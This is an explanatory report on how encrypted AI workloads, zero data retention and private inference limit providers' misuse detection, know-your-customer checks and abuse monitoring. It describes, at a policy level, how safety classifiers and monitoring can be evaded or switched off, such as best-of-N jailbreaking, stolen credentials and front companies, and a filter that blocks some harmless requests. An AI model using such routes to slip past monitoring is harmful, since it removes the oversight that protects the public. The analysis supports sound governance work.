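# What providers lose in misuse detection when customer AI workloads are fully encrypted

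## What does encryption hide from a provider, and what stays visible?

Companies that rent out computers or sell access to AI models can detect misuse partly by checking the prompts customers send, the answers models return, and the programs running on rented machines. Confidential computing hides much of this from them. It is a set of hardware features that keep a customer's data and code unreadable to the machine's operator, even during processing. An encrypted workload is an AI job whose data and code stay encrypted in storage, in transit and during processing. The operator cannot read it, whether the customer is a hospital summarizing patient notes or somebody writing malware.

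### The parties, and three ways of using a model

A compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, rents out chips and machines on which customers run their own software. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, offers access to an AI model as a service, often using machines rented from a compute provider. Google does both. A reseller may buy machine time or model access from these companies and sell it to customers, in which case the original provider may have only the reseller's name on the account.

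Most people use a model through its maker's service. They send prompts to the model provider's servers, which run the model and send back answers. The model provider controls the software on those servers and can read everything that passes through it. If another company hosts the servers, that company can read it too. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for confidential model serving, lists the host's ability to examine a virtual machine's memory among the basic risks of cloud AI.

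A customer can instead rent chips and run its own software on them, for example to train a model or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. No model provider is involved, so the compute provider is the only outsider that could see the job. On an ordinary machine, it can do so through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor manages the memory of all the virtual machines and can read it.

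To the customer, private inference looks much like the ordinary service. But on the server, prompts and answers are readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected part of a processor or a protected virtual machine. Neither the host's staff nor the model provider's staff can access them.

A workload can be hidden from the compute provider but visible to the model provider, or the reverse. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes someone who hosts an AI assistant in one of Amazon's protected enclaves and checks the hardware's proof that the right software is running. Amazon cannot read the workload, but the assistant sends its prompts over the network to Anthropic's model Claude, so Anthropic receives all of them in readable form. Conversely, NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture that puts a proprietary model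 inside the customer's own environment, where the model's maker sees neither the inputs nor the outputs.

NVIDIA, whose chips run most of these workloads, describes a three-way trust problem in *Confidential Computing for AI*. Model owners fear that the host will steal their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Customers fear that the host or the model provider will read their data. Infrastructure providers fear that a customer's code will attack the cluster. This last fear is about harm to the provider's own machines. The list doesn't include customers who use a healthy machine to harm outsiders, and the design does nothing in particular to help a provider notice such misuse.

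### From power-on to the first prompt

Disk encryption protects stored data, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, protects data on the network. Neither protects data while a program is processing it, because an ordinary processor needs that data unencrypted in memory. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI company Cohere describes this as the remaining gap that confidential computing closes.

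Closing it starts at power-on. The machine loads its software in stages, first the firmware, then a bootloader, then the core of the operating system, and it records a measurement of each stage. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. The chip keeps a running fingerprint in a special register and extends it at every stage:

new value = hash(old value followed by the fingerprint of the next stage)

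The final value therefore depends on everything that loaded and the order in which it loaded, so nobody can load an altered operating system and get the same value. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computation for AI models also have a stricter rule. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

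Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor features that NVIDIA's design relies on, put a whole virtual machine inside the TEE. The processor generates an encryption key, keeps it where no software can read it, and encrypts whatever it sends to the memory chips. The hypervisor still assigns memory and devices to the virtual machine, but it can read that memory only as ciphertext. Gloria Z notes that the pattern of memory accesses remains visible.

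The protection must also cover the GPU. The driver inside the protected virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties establish a secret over a line that others can overhear. Data then passes between processor and GPU encrypted, through a shared staging area, and is decrypted only in the GPU's protected memory. One protected virtual machine can hold up to eight GPUs. The direct links between those GPUs carry encrypted traffic on Blackwell chips, but not in the eight-GPU mode of the older Hopper chips.

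"Fully encrypted" is slightly loose wording, because plaintext exists inside the chips during computation. A program running inside the TEE can therefore read a prompt that no employee can, which matters a good deal for misuse detection.

Attestation lets the customer check these protections without having to take the operator's word for them. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of their measurements with a key that traces back to a secret key built into the chip at the factory. A verification service, usually Intel's or NVIDIA's rather than the operator's, checks the signatures and compares the measurements with known good values.

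Secrets enter the machine only after that check. In NVIDIA's sequence, a key broker releases decryption keys into the protected memory once the evidence has passed. A model provider can use the same mechanism to place valuable weights on somebody else's hardware. It ships the files encrypted, and the keys are released only after the check confirms what the machine is running.

The customer now has a signed report about a genuine machine and a public key for encrypting the prompt, but the key must be tied to that machine. Otherwise, an attacker in the middle can pass along the genuine report and substitute a different key. In the *OpenPcc* design, the server generates its key pair at start-up, keeps the private key inside the TEE, and submits the public key when it asks for attestation. The verifier hashes the public key together with a single-use number and puts the result into the signed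 report. The customer's software recomputes the hash and ends the connection if the values differ. It also checks that the signature is valid, debugging is off, and the firmware is the expected version. The two sides then derive a session key, and the gateway that routes requests handles only ciphertext and an address label. The server wipes the prompt and its working memory before it sends the answer.

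Attestation proves only that specific code is running on specific hardware in a specific configuration. Code that copies every prompt to another server can still pass attestation. The hardware also has limits, and researchers have broken several TEEs in practice.

### Promises, and keys for stored data

Unlike encryption, zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual promise that the provider does not keep prompts and answers after it has processed a request. During the request, the provider's machines may well hold the text in readable form, and automated checks run over it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes checks that evaluate each interaction individually, without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under ZDR because the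 law obliges it to report such material.

Under ZDR, the model provider can still block a request as it arrives, but it cannot go back a week later and read what an account had been doing. The provider can also withdraw its promise not to retain data. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

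Customer-managed keys protect stored data. The customer controls the keys and the provider's staff hold no copy, so staff cannot read the data without the customer's help. OpenAI is developing an option of this kind for content stored on its infrastructure. These keys alone do not protect data in use. Software has to decrypt stored text before running a model on it, and if it does so outside a TEE, the machine's operator can in principle read the text.

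These measures can be combined. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes an arrangement in which the hardware keeps the plaintext inside the TEE and ZDR ensures that it exists only while the request lasts.

### Why not compute on data that is never decrypted?

Homomorphic encryption would be more thorough. The server computes directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result, without holding a key. No plaintext would exist in any of the provider's chips, so nobody would have to trust a chip maker to keep it secret. A safety program on the server would also be unable to read the data.

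Homomorphic encryption is far too slow to be usable. *OpenPcc* cites a homomorphic system called THOR that generates about 0.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. The paper's own TEE-based prototype, running Meta's small open-weight model Llama-3 8B, delivers 88 tokens per second to a single user, about 440 times as many. *OpenPcc* puts the gap at four orders of magnitude, which fits the prototype's combined output for many simultaneous users.

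The figure of 0.2 tokens per second probably overstates the technique's speed. *MOAI* (2026) needs 2.36 minutes on a GPU to process an input of up to 128 tokens with BERT, a model that reads text but does not write it. Writing is much harder because every new token requires another pass through the model. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) ran the whole writing loop under encryption on NVIDIA's H100 chips, using GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and took 544 seconds to generate one token.

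Much of that time goes to bootstrapping, the operation that refreshes an encrypted number. The server can multiply an encrypted number only so many times before refreshing it, and a language model requires many multiplications. Better scheduling and reuse of earlier work cut the refreshes per token from 11,751 to 1,072, which brought the time down from 4,715 seconds. Under the same cost model, refreshing alone would take 0.44 hours per token for Llama-3 8B, with a text only 32 tokens long.

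*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) presents Themis, a system that evaluated all 32 layers of that model homomorphically on a single H100 with a 128-token input. Scheduling produced a nearly ninefold gain, which suggests that further gains are achievable. But homomorphic evaluation still takes minutes per token on small models, which is far too slow for a commercial service. For now, hiding a large model's inputs from the provider requires a TEE.

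### Who can still see what

The table below shows who can technically see each signal, regardless of what contracts allow. "Both" means the model provider and the compute provider. The table assumes these are different companies; a company that owns both the data center and the model can see the signals listed for either.

| Signal | Ordinary model service | Own software on ordinary rented chips | Own software on confidential rented chips | Private inference |
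|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Model provider | Compute provider | Compute provider | Model provider, though some designs separate the user from the request |
| Network address | Model provider | Compute provider | Compute provider | Model provider, unless a relay hides it |
| Prompt | Both | Compute provider | Customer only | Customer only |
| Output | Both | Compute provider | Customer only | Customer only |
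| Code on the machine | Both (it is the model provider's code) | Compute provider | Customer only | Model provider, and outsiders where it publishes the code |
| Model weights | Both | Compute provider | Customer only | Model provider |
| Hardware performance counters | Both | Compute provider | Nobody | Nobody |
| Traffic volume and timing | Both | Compute provider | Compute provider | Both |
| Power draw | Compute provider | Compute provider | Compute provider | Compute provider |
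| Chip-hours | Both | Compute provider | Compute provider | Both |

Under private inference, the model provider loses the most visibility, going from reading everything to holding only metadata (facts about use other than its content). The compute provider that hosts the model loses less information it could have acted on, because it sees the model provider as one large tenant and has no accounts for the thousands of people using the model. When a customer rents chips directly, the compute provider is the only company that could have caught misuse. Encryption then hides the content from it, but it can still see the account, the bill and measurements taken from outside the workload.

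Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes what the company still receives from its private inference service. The name of the model being called stays readable because the load balancer needs it to route the request. Cohere and its host also get latency, throughput and utilization figures, and they can see when traffic flows and how many bytes it contains.

Providers also lose access to hardware performance counters, which are GPU registers that tally how the chip is working. Developers use them to tune their programs, and a compute provider could use them to guess what sort of job is running without reading any of it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the NVIDIA chip disables the counters in full confidential mode because somebody could infer the device's behavior from them. A separate development mode keeps the encryption and unblocks the counters, but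 it may not help providers much, since NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its profiling software rules out profiling in any confidential mode.

The customer loses these tools too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the chip's ordinary event timers could return negative durations, and that GPU tracing in one of NVIDIA's profilers turned off automatically. NVIDIA deliberately restricts the timers to block attacks that measure how long operations take.

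Confidential mode also tightly restricts other access to the GPU. Servers normally have a management controller, a small separate computer that gives technicians full access to the machine. In confidential mode, this controller receives only anonymous information about the card's health. The host can access only a limited set of the GPU's registers, which it needs to manage the card.

Electricity use is harder to hide. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode leaves energy use unchanged, or lowers it slightly because the GPU spends more time waiting for data. A compute provider that meters power at the rack can therefore still see the overall level of power use with little distortion. Telling one kind of job from another would require the finer rise and fall of the power trace, and this finding does not establish whether that survives equally well.

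The operator can also still shut down an encrypted workload. Cohere's *Security Model* excludes availability from the design's protections, because whoever runs the infrastructure still schedules the protected machine and can stop or restart it. A provider that learns of misuse from another source can therefore cut the customer off without reading the customer's data.

Whether a provider can identify who sent a prompt depends on a design choice that has little to do with TEEs. Some designs, including Apple's, route requests through a third-party relay so that the server handling the prompt does not learn the sender's network address. The *OpenPcc* design also calls for a relay, but the prototype lacks one and still exposes the address to its gateway. *OpenPcc* compares existing systems and classifies Apple's and Google's services as anonymous for the user, but not Anthropic's published design.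 This distinction would matter to a misuse investigator at least as much as the encryption. A provider that cannot read prompts but knows who sent them can still question the sender or compare accounts. If requests arrive through a relay with no account attached, the provider has very little information with which to start an investigation.

### What it costs, and who uses it

Asad and Grunseid argue that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved a machine's output, but they found that well-configured model serving on NVIDIA's B200 chips lost only about 1–3% of its throughput. They work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result, but their method is careful. They used the same machine, disks and GPUs throughout and changed only the confidential settings. Unmodified software lost 30–40% in some configurations, largely because each piece of work sent to the GPU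 takes about 12 microseconds longer through the encrypted channel, and unoptimized software sends many small pieces. In a synthetic test, bundling the pieces into one submission reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the chips.

Other measurements are similar. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance on the newer B300. Its results show throughput falling by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of just under 4% across fourteen settings, so the advertised figure is near the favorable end of that range. On the older H100, *OpenPcc* added a median of 6.73% to the wait for the first token and slowed the rest of the answer by 3.78%. The worst case was a 28.9% longer wait, for a single very short prompt. Attestation takes about two seconds there,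 but the customer's software can reuse the result for several minutes. All of these figures come from people with a system to promote, but they agree closely enough that a slowdown of a few percent for serving a model seems well supported. That gives a customer with sensitive data little reason to go without encryption.

Adoption began with consumer products. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the phone on servers with Apple's own chips. Meta uses TEEs for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google offers Private AI Compute. Gloria Z counts all three as in production. They differ in how easily outsiders can check them. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware used to verify it, and that Google publishes neither its code nor the finished programs for inspection.

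Cohere released a comparable product for business customers on September 16, 2026. Its Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models, and the new version runs it on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, paired with Intel or AMD processors. Neither Cohere, as the model provider, nor the host, as the compute provider, can read the contents. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that the confidential version costs the same as the standard one. Cohere plans to open the full serving software to outside auditors.

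The largest model companies are further behind. Anthropic published a high-level design for confidential inference in 2025, but no implementation that others could deploy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes prompts and responses that stay encrypted while attested, isolated hardware processes them, and a companion system that looks for misuse without storing customer data. OpenAI lists the product as an alpha, its label for an early test. It is adding confidential hardware for a much wider rollout but has not announced a date or a price, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026).

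## Do know-your-customer checks still work?

A provider that can't read a customer's workloads still knows who signed the contract and who pays the bill. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the provider verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, and keeps checking while the service runs. Encryption doesn't affect most of these checks, because the evidence is in company registers and invoices. It does affect the check on what the customer actually does with the machines, which was already weak without encryption.

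### A scheme borrowed from banks

US banks have to identify their customers and those customers' real owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. Microsoft had already suggested the idea, but Egan and Heim worked out what the checks would contain. Their immediate concern was a gap in US export controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could rent one, and US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting.

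The scheme would apply only to very large customers. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into a number of operations, and the full checks would begin as a customer neared the number used to train the largest models of 2023. The provider would then collect proof of incorporation, the names of the directors, and the details of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would verify these against government registries and compare them with sanctions lists and the Entity List, the US register of organizations under export restrictions. The customer would describe its purpose in general terms. Afterwards, the provider would watch for growth beyond the declared project or use that didn't fit it, and report high-risk customers to the government.

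*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for compute providers. They would secure models and data against theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify certain facts about customers and their workloads, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something comparable when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

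Encryption weakens record keeping the least. If someone discovers misuse elsewhere, billing records can connect it to a real person even if nobody has read the job. Verification is more limited. Heim and colleagues think a provider can establish a workload's type (such as large-scale training or serving a finished model) and how much compute it used. They concede that, without access to the customer's code and data, the provider can't establish what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

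Encryption weakens KYC less than one might expect, because neither proposal has providers routinely inspect the contents of customers' workloads. Egan and Heim designed theirs to avoid this, partly because they expected an industry backlash against anything that intruded on privacy.

### Which parts encryption touches

Providers can still check a customer's identity when workloads are encrypted, because the paperwork doesn't pass through the encrypted machine. Egan and Heim expect companies to have it at hand, since their banks already require it. Providers can also still check who owns the company, although ownership is harder to verify. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit has had trouble for years with shell companies that hide their real owners, and it would have the same trouble even if no workloads were encrypted.

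Sanctions screening mostly means comparing names with lists. Egan and Heim add softer warning signs, such as unclear funding, network addresses in a country of concern, and large flows of data to or from one. A compute provider can still use all of these when a customer's machine is encrypted. But a model provider whose private inference service uses an anonymizing relay can't connect a prompt to the person it checked, however thorough the check was.

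The provider's sales records include the size of the order, the type of cluster and how its chips are networked. Egan and Heim suggest using the cluster type and networking as a starting point for judging what a customer is doing, because training a model and serving it tend to need different arrangements.

The first difficulty is checking a customer's declared purpose. The provider can still ask for a statement and judge whether it is plausible. For example, a company that says it develops drugs ought to have chemists. But Egan and Heim admit that such statements are hard to verify, partly because of confidential computing.

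With full encryption, providers can still do only some of their continuing checks on use. They can measure how much a customer uses, and may be able to infer whether the job is training or serving, but they can't see what the job is about. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, compares selling chips with renting them out. It rates control over end use as "possible" for rented chips, on the evidence that providers can see the volume of use, which can indicate a project's scale and potential risk. That rating seems generous, because a company that designs medicines on a thousand chips can get the same invoice as one that uses them to design poisons.

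Identity and billing checks broadly still work under encryption, while the check on end use largely fails. But on an ordinary machine, the end-use check was mostly a fallback, since the provider could technically inspect the workload if something else raised suspicion. Encryption removes that option. It also makes the remaining checks less reliable than they appear, because a provider that has been fooled about a customer's identity has fewer chances to find out.

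### Four ways past an identity check

Stolen credentials defeat know-your-customer checks most directly, because the provider verified a real company but someone else is using its account. If the provider can read the workload, it might notice that an account that always ran accounting software now runs something quite different. Encryption hides that change, so the provider sees only the same account, perhaps with a new network address and a bigger bill. If usage hardly changes, the customer is more likely than the provider to notice the intrusion.

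A front company lies about its business, but its papers are genuine, so the registry confirms that it exists. Its declared owners may be real people who don't make the decisions. Without encryption, the provider could discover the lie by seeing, for example, that a supposed logistics firm is training a model on someone else's military data. With encryption, the provider can observe the workload only from outside, and what it sees can be consistent with the company's false account.

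Resellers weaken know-your-customer checks even when nobody lies. The original provider checks the reseller, and the reseller is supposed to check its own customers, so the checks are only as good as those of the laxest company in the chain. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate which customers are subletting. That is harder on encrypted machines, because the provider can't see whether a customer's software serves the customer's own staff or outside clients.

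A developer could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a large project across several providers, so that each sees only a modest customer. When US law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began breaking up their deposits in the same way. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies compare lists and learn only which entries they share. A provider would then learn that a customer near the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere, without learning about clients it doesn't share with other providers. They also propose that the Commerce Department collect regional totals every six months, which might show a suspicious rise in orders just under the threshold.

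Know-your-customer matching needs no access to content, so encryption doesn't affect it. But it relies on names, so it can't link orders that a buyer places through a different front company each time. Providers that could read the jobs might recognize the same code in several places.

### A drug company rents 64 chips

Suppose a company says it does drug research, passes every check, and rents 64 chips in confidential mode. The table lists what a conscientious compute provider could confirm if it repeated its checks.

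| Question | Month one | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company exist, and who runs it? | Yes, according to registries | Yes, with any registered changes |
| Who owns it? | The declared owners, as far as registries go | The same, with any changes that the company or a registry reports |
| Is it under sanctions? | Not on that day's lists | Not on the current lists |
| Who pays? | The source of the first payment | Six months of payments, and any change in their source |
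| How much does it use? | 64 chips ordered | Up to about 280,000 chip-hours |
| Does the pattern fit the order? | Too early to tell | Partly, from hours, traffic, power draw and connecting addresses |
| Who is using the machines? | Somebody with valid credentials | Somebody with valid credentials |
| Is the work drug research? | The company says so | The company said so |

After six months of service, the provider has learned a good deal about the customer's finances and habits, but nothing about what matters most for safety, which is whether the customer's work is harmful. Software that searches for medicines and software that searches for lethal molecules may use the same chips for the same number of hours and send out files of the same size.

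Sixty-four chips are also far too few to trigger the scheme Egan and Heim designed. They acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, but they leave those models to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to catch them would create too much paperwork for providers. The customer in this example would therefore face the full set of checks only if the provider chose to run them.

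Know-your-customer records are still useful. If police or a former employee report misuse in the sixth month of a rental, the provider can identify the company that rented the machines, who vouched for that company and where its money came from, and can shut the machines down the same day. Without such a tip, the provider has no particular reason to act.

### The law in late 2026

The general US rule on cloud customers is still a proposal. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft that would require US cloud companies to run a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers. They would also have to report transactions with foreigners that could result in training large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The draft covers customers' foreign owners, using the same 25% threshold as Egan and Heim, and applies to US and foreign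 resellers, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Heim and colleagues wanted to go further by having providers keep records on domestic customers who work on frontier AI.

Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and Commerce appears not to have acted on it since. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, also treats the final rule as pending and says providers will have a year to comply once it is issued. The post adds that by January 2026 BIS had made customer checks a condition of export licenses for advanced AI chips.

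The larger change came through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center abroad could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that wasn't allowed to buy them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made that much harder on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if the sender knows that the center will supply significant computing power to certain companies, either directly or indirectly, such as through a reseller. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Data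 centers must do "robust due diligence" on who owns their customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. This is roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that pool their resources over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a tenant over linked sites. A tenant who rents from several unconnected operators seems harder to catch. The rule also applies when a data center's customers change after the chips arrive. Centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, and BIS is taking comments until January 19.

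Nearly all of this is a test of ownership, which encryption doesn't interfere with. But the rule also requires no license for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because BIS doesn't consider them the same threat. This exemption depends on end use, which the operator may have given up the ability to observe by offering encryption. If a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 encrypted chips and says they suggest shoes, the data center can check that the retailer sells shoes, but not what the chips are doing.

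Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) summarizes the bill as requiring a Commerce Department license for foreigners to access controlled technology remotely, through a cloud or similar system. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate, where it is before the Banking Committee. The latest available status, in PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, shows no movement since.

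Two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Legal cover for reporting would help a provider that already suspects misuse, but it would do little for one whose customers' workloads are all encrypted, because that provider will seldom have grounds for suspicion beyond an odd payment or a strange traffic pattern.

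### Checking people harder because their work is hidden

A provider can also decide in advance whom it trusts with a dangerous capability. Under vetted access, customers who pass stronger checks get a model, or a degree of privacy, that the general public doesn't. For example, a security firm may need a model that finds exploitable flaws, and a biology lab may need one that answers questions it shouldn't answer for the general public.

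How much vetting makes up for lost visibility is partly arithmetic. The amount of undetected misuse depends on the share of users who mean harm, multiplied by the share of those whom the provider fails to catch:

undetected misuse = harmful share × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a provider that reads prompts catches 80% of harmful users, and one that doesn't catches 20%. These numbers are only illustrative. The share that escapes rises from 20% to 80%, so vetting has to cut the number of harmful users to a quarter for no more of them to escape than before. That seems achievable when the customers are known hospitals or banks' security teams, but less plausible when anyone who fills in a form can get access. If vetted customers also get a more dangerous model, vetting has to cut the number further.

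Anthropic's practice suggests that it doesn't regard vetting customers as a full substitute for misuse detection. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models whose abilities, for example in cybersecurity or scientific reasoning, create elevated risk if misused. Of these, the Mythos models, most recently Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, are available only to approved partners, while the Fable models are on general sale. Although Anthropic knows who the approved partners are, it applies the same default 30-day retention to them as to everyone else, because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests.

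Anthropic does relax the rule for Fable. Eligible organizations can temporarily use the Fable models under zero data retention while the company introduces a longer-term arrangement that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The offer is limited to a customer's internal business applications. That restriction makes sense as a KYC measure because the customer's staff use an internal tool, whereas a public product brings in people Anthropic never checked. Some companies that build products on Claude may pass the option on to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic, which raises the earlier problem with resellers again.

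Anthropic also keeps running its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests as they arrive, on all this traffic. It can withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses it.

A compute provider could copy the vetting and reserve large encrypted clusters for customers that pass deeper checks. It couldn't copy the classifiers so easily, because customers choose the software that runs on rented chips, and nothing inside the encrypted machine checks for misuse unless the customer agrees to run a monitor. If a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password misused a vetted company's cluster, the provider would have to hear about it from somebody else.

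## How much abuse monitoring depends on reading prompts?

A model provider has more to lose from encryption than a compute provider, because it runs abuse monitoring on text it can read. Abuse monitoring is the automated and human review that finds and stops harmful use. It works in stages, and most later stages need text that an earlier stage saved.

### From the first check to the last warning

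The table shows what each privacy measure does to the stages. It assumes that the provider hasn't put any monitoring software inside the TEE.

| Stage | Under ZDR | Under private inference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier checks each request | Works | Stops |
| Refusal, or rerouting to another model | Works | Only the model's own refusals remain |
| Storage of prompts and answers | Stops, with rare legal exceptions | Nothing readable to store |
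| Correlation across sessions and accounts | At most labels and metadata | Metadata only |
| Human review | Stops, with the same exceptions | Stops |
| Action against the account | Works, with less evidence | Works, on metadata or an outside report |
| Warning others | Few details of the misuse | Account details only |

Abuse monitoring starts with safety classifiers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers on prompts and answers to grade harmful content by category and severity. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes the same first step. ZDR doesn't affect this step, but under private inference the classifier would have to run inside the TEE alongside the model.

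When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's system can use the classifier's label to block the request and pass it to another model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic estimates that this happens in under 5% of sessions, and the filter is cautious enough to catch some harmless requests. Encryption can disable this filter, but not the model's trained tendency to refuse.

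Storage lets a provider recheck traffic that its classifiers missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report. The setting that disabled the classifiers had also disabled the log of their warnings. But Anthropic still had transcripts, which it would not have had for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and it ran a newer model over them. That model flagged 62 transcripts that were not from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic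 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Next, the provider looks for patterns. Microsoft's system scores each customer on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behavior seems deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, raise the score. Depending on the contract, a provider that promises not to keep prompts and answers may still keep the classifier's labels. It might then know that an account set off the cybersecurity filter forty times last week, but not what the prompts said.

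By default, Microsoft reviews flagged material with another AI model, which doesn't store the text. Employees review it when confidence in the automated review is too low, and they need a manager's approval and a secured workstation to see the text. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to have human review switched off. Microsoft warns them that detection "may be less accurate" without it, but doesn't give a figure. It also limits who can apply and may set stricter criteria for some advanced models.

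A provider can close an account even if it can't read the traffic. Before doing so, Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or repeated cases, allows time to explain or fix the problem. Explanations are much harder to judge without the prompts. If a customer replies that its suspicious requests were an authorized test of its own network, a provider that stored the prompts can check whose network it was. A provider that didn't has to take the customer's word or risk cutting off a legitimate business.

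Full encryption would also limit what providers can tell others about attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company's investigators share intelligence about attackers with authorities and other companies. With only metadata, they could share network addresses and payment details, but not the attackers' malware or lists of targets.

Reports of child sexual abuse material depend almost entirely on content. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. About five in six came from hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known images. The matching software needs the readable file, so under private inference it too would have to run inside the TEE and have some way to send a report out.

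### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that its most capable models needed the storage stage. Since June 9 it has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says consumer accounts saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, including those that reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Forrester notes that the rule overrode those existing agreements, and organizations could avoid it only by staying with other models.

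When a customer uses the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's agent platform, the stored text stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud rather than with Anthropic. For those customers, the rule created a new store of readable prompts at the compute provider and gave the model provider a new power to review them.

Anthropic names three kinds of attack that become visible only across many requests: best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works; espionage by governments; and campaigns that steal data and demand a ransom. Forrester says Anthropic also wants the request data to reduce false alarms in its filters and has promised not to train new models on it.

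Anthropic's launch-day help page, which lebovic reposted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, allowed a small group of approved reviewers to open a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Their tools blocked copying, downloading and export, and they couldn't alter the log of who had looked at what. Anthropic has since loosened the wording. The page now gives a flag only as an example of what can lead to human review, and it no longer includes the word "serious" or the sentence about copying, though the tools may well still block copying. Anthropic published the technical details in a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, which JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* recommends to its readers.

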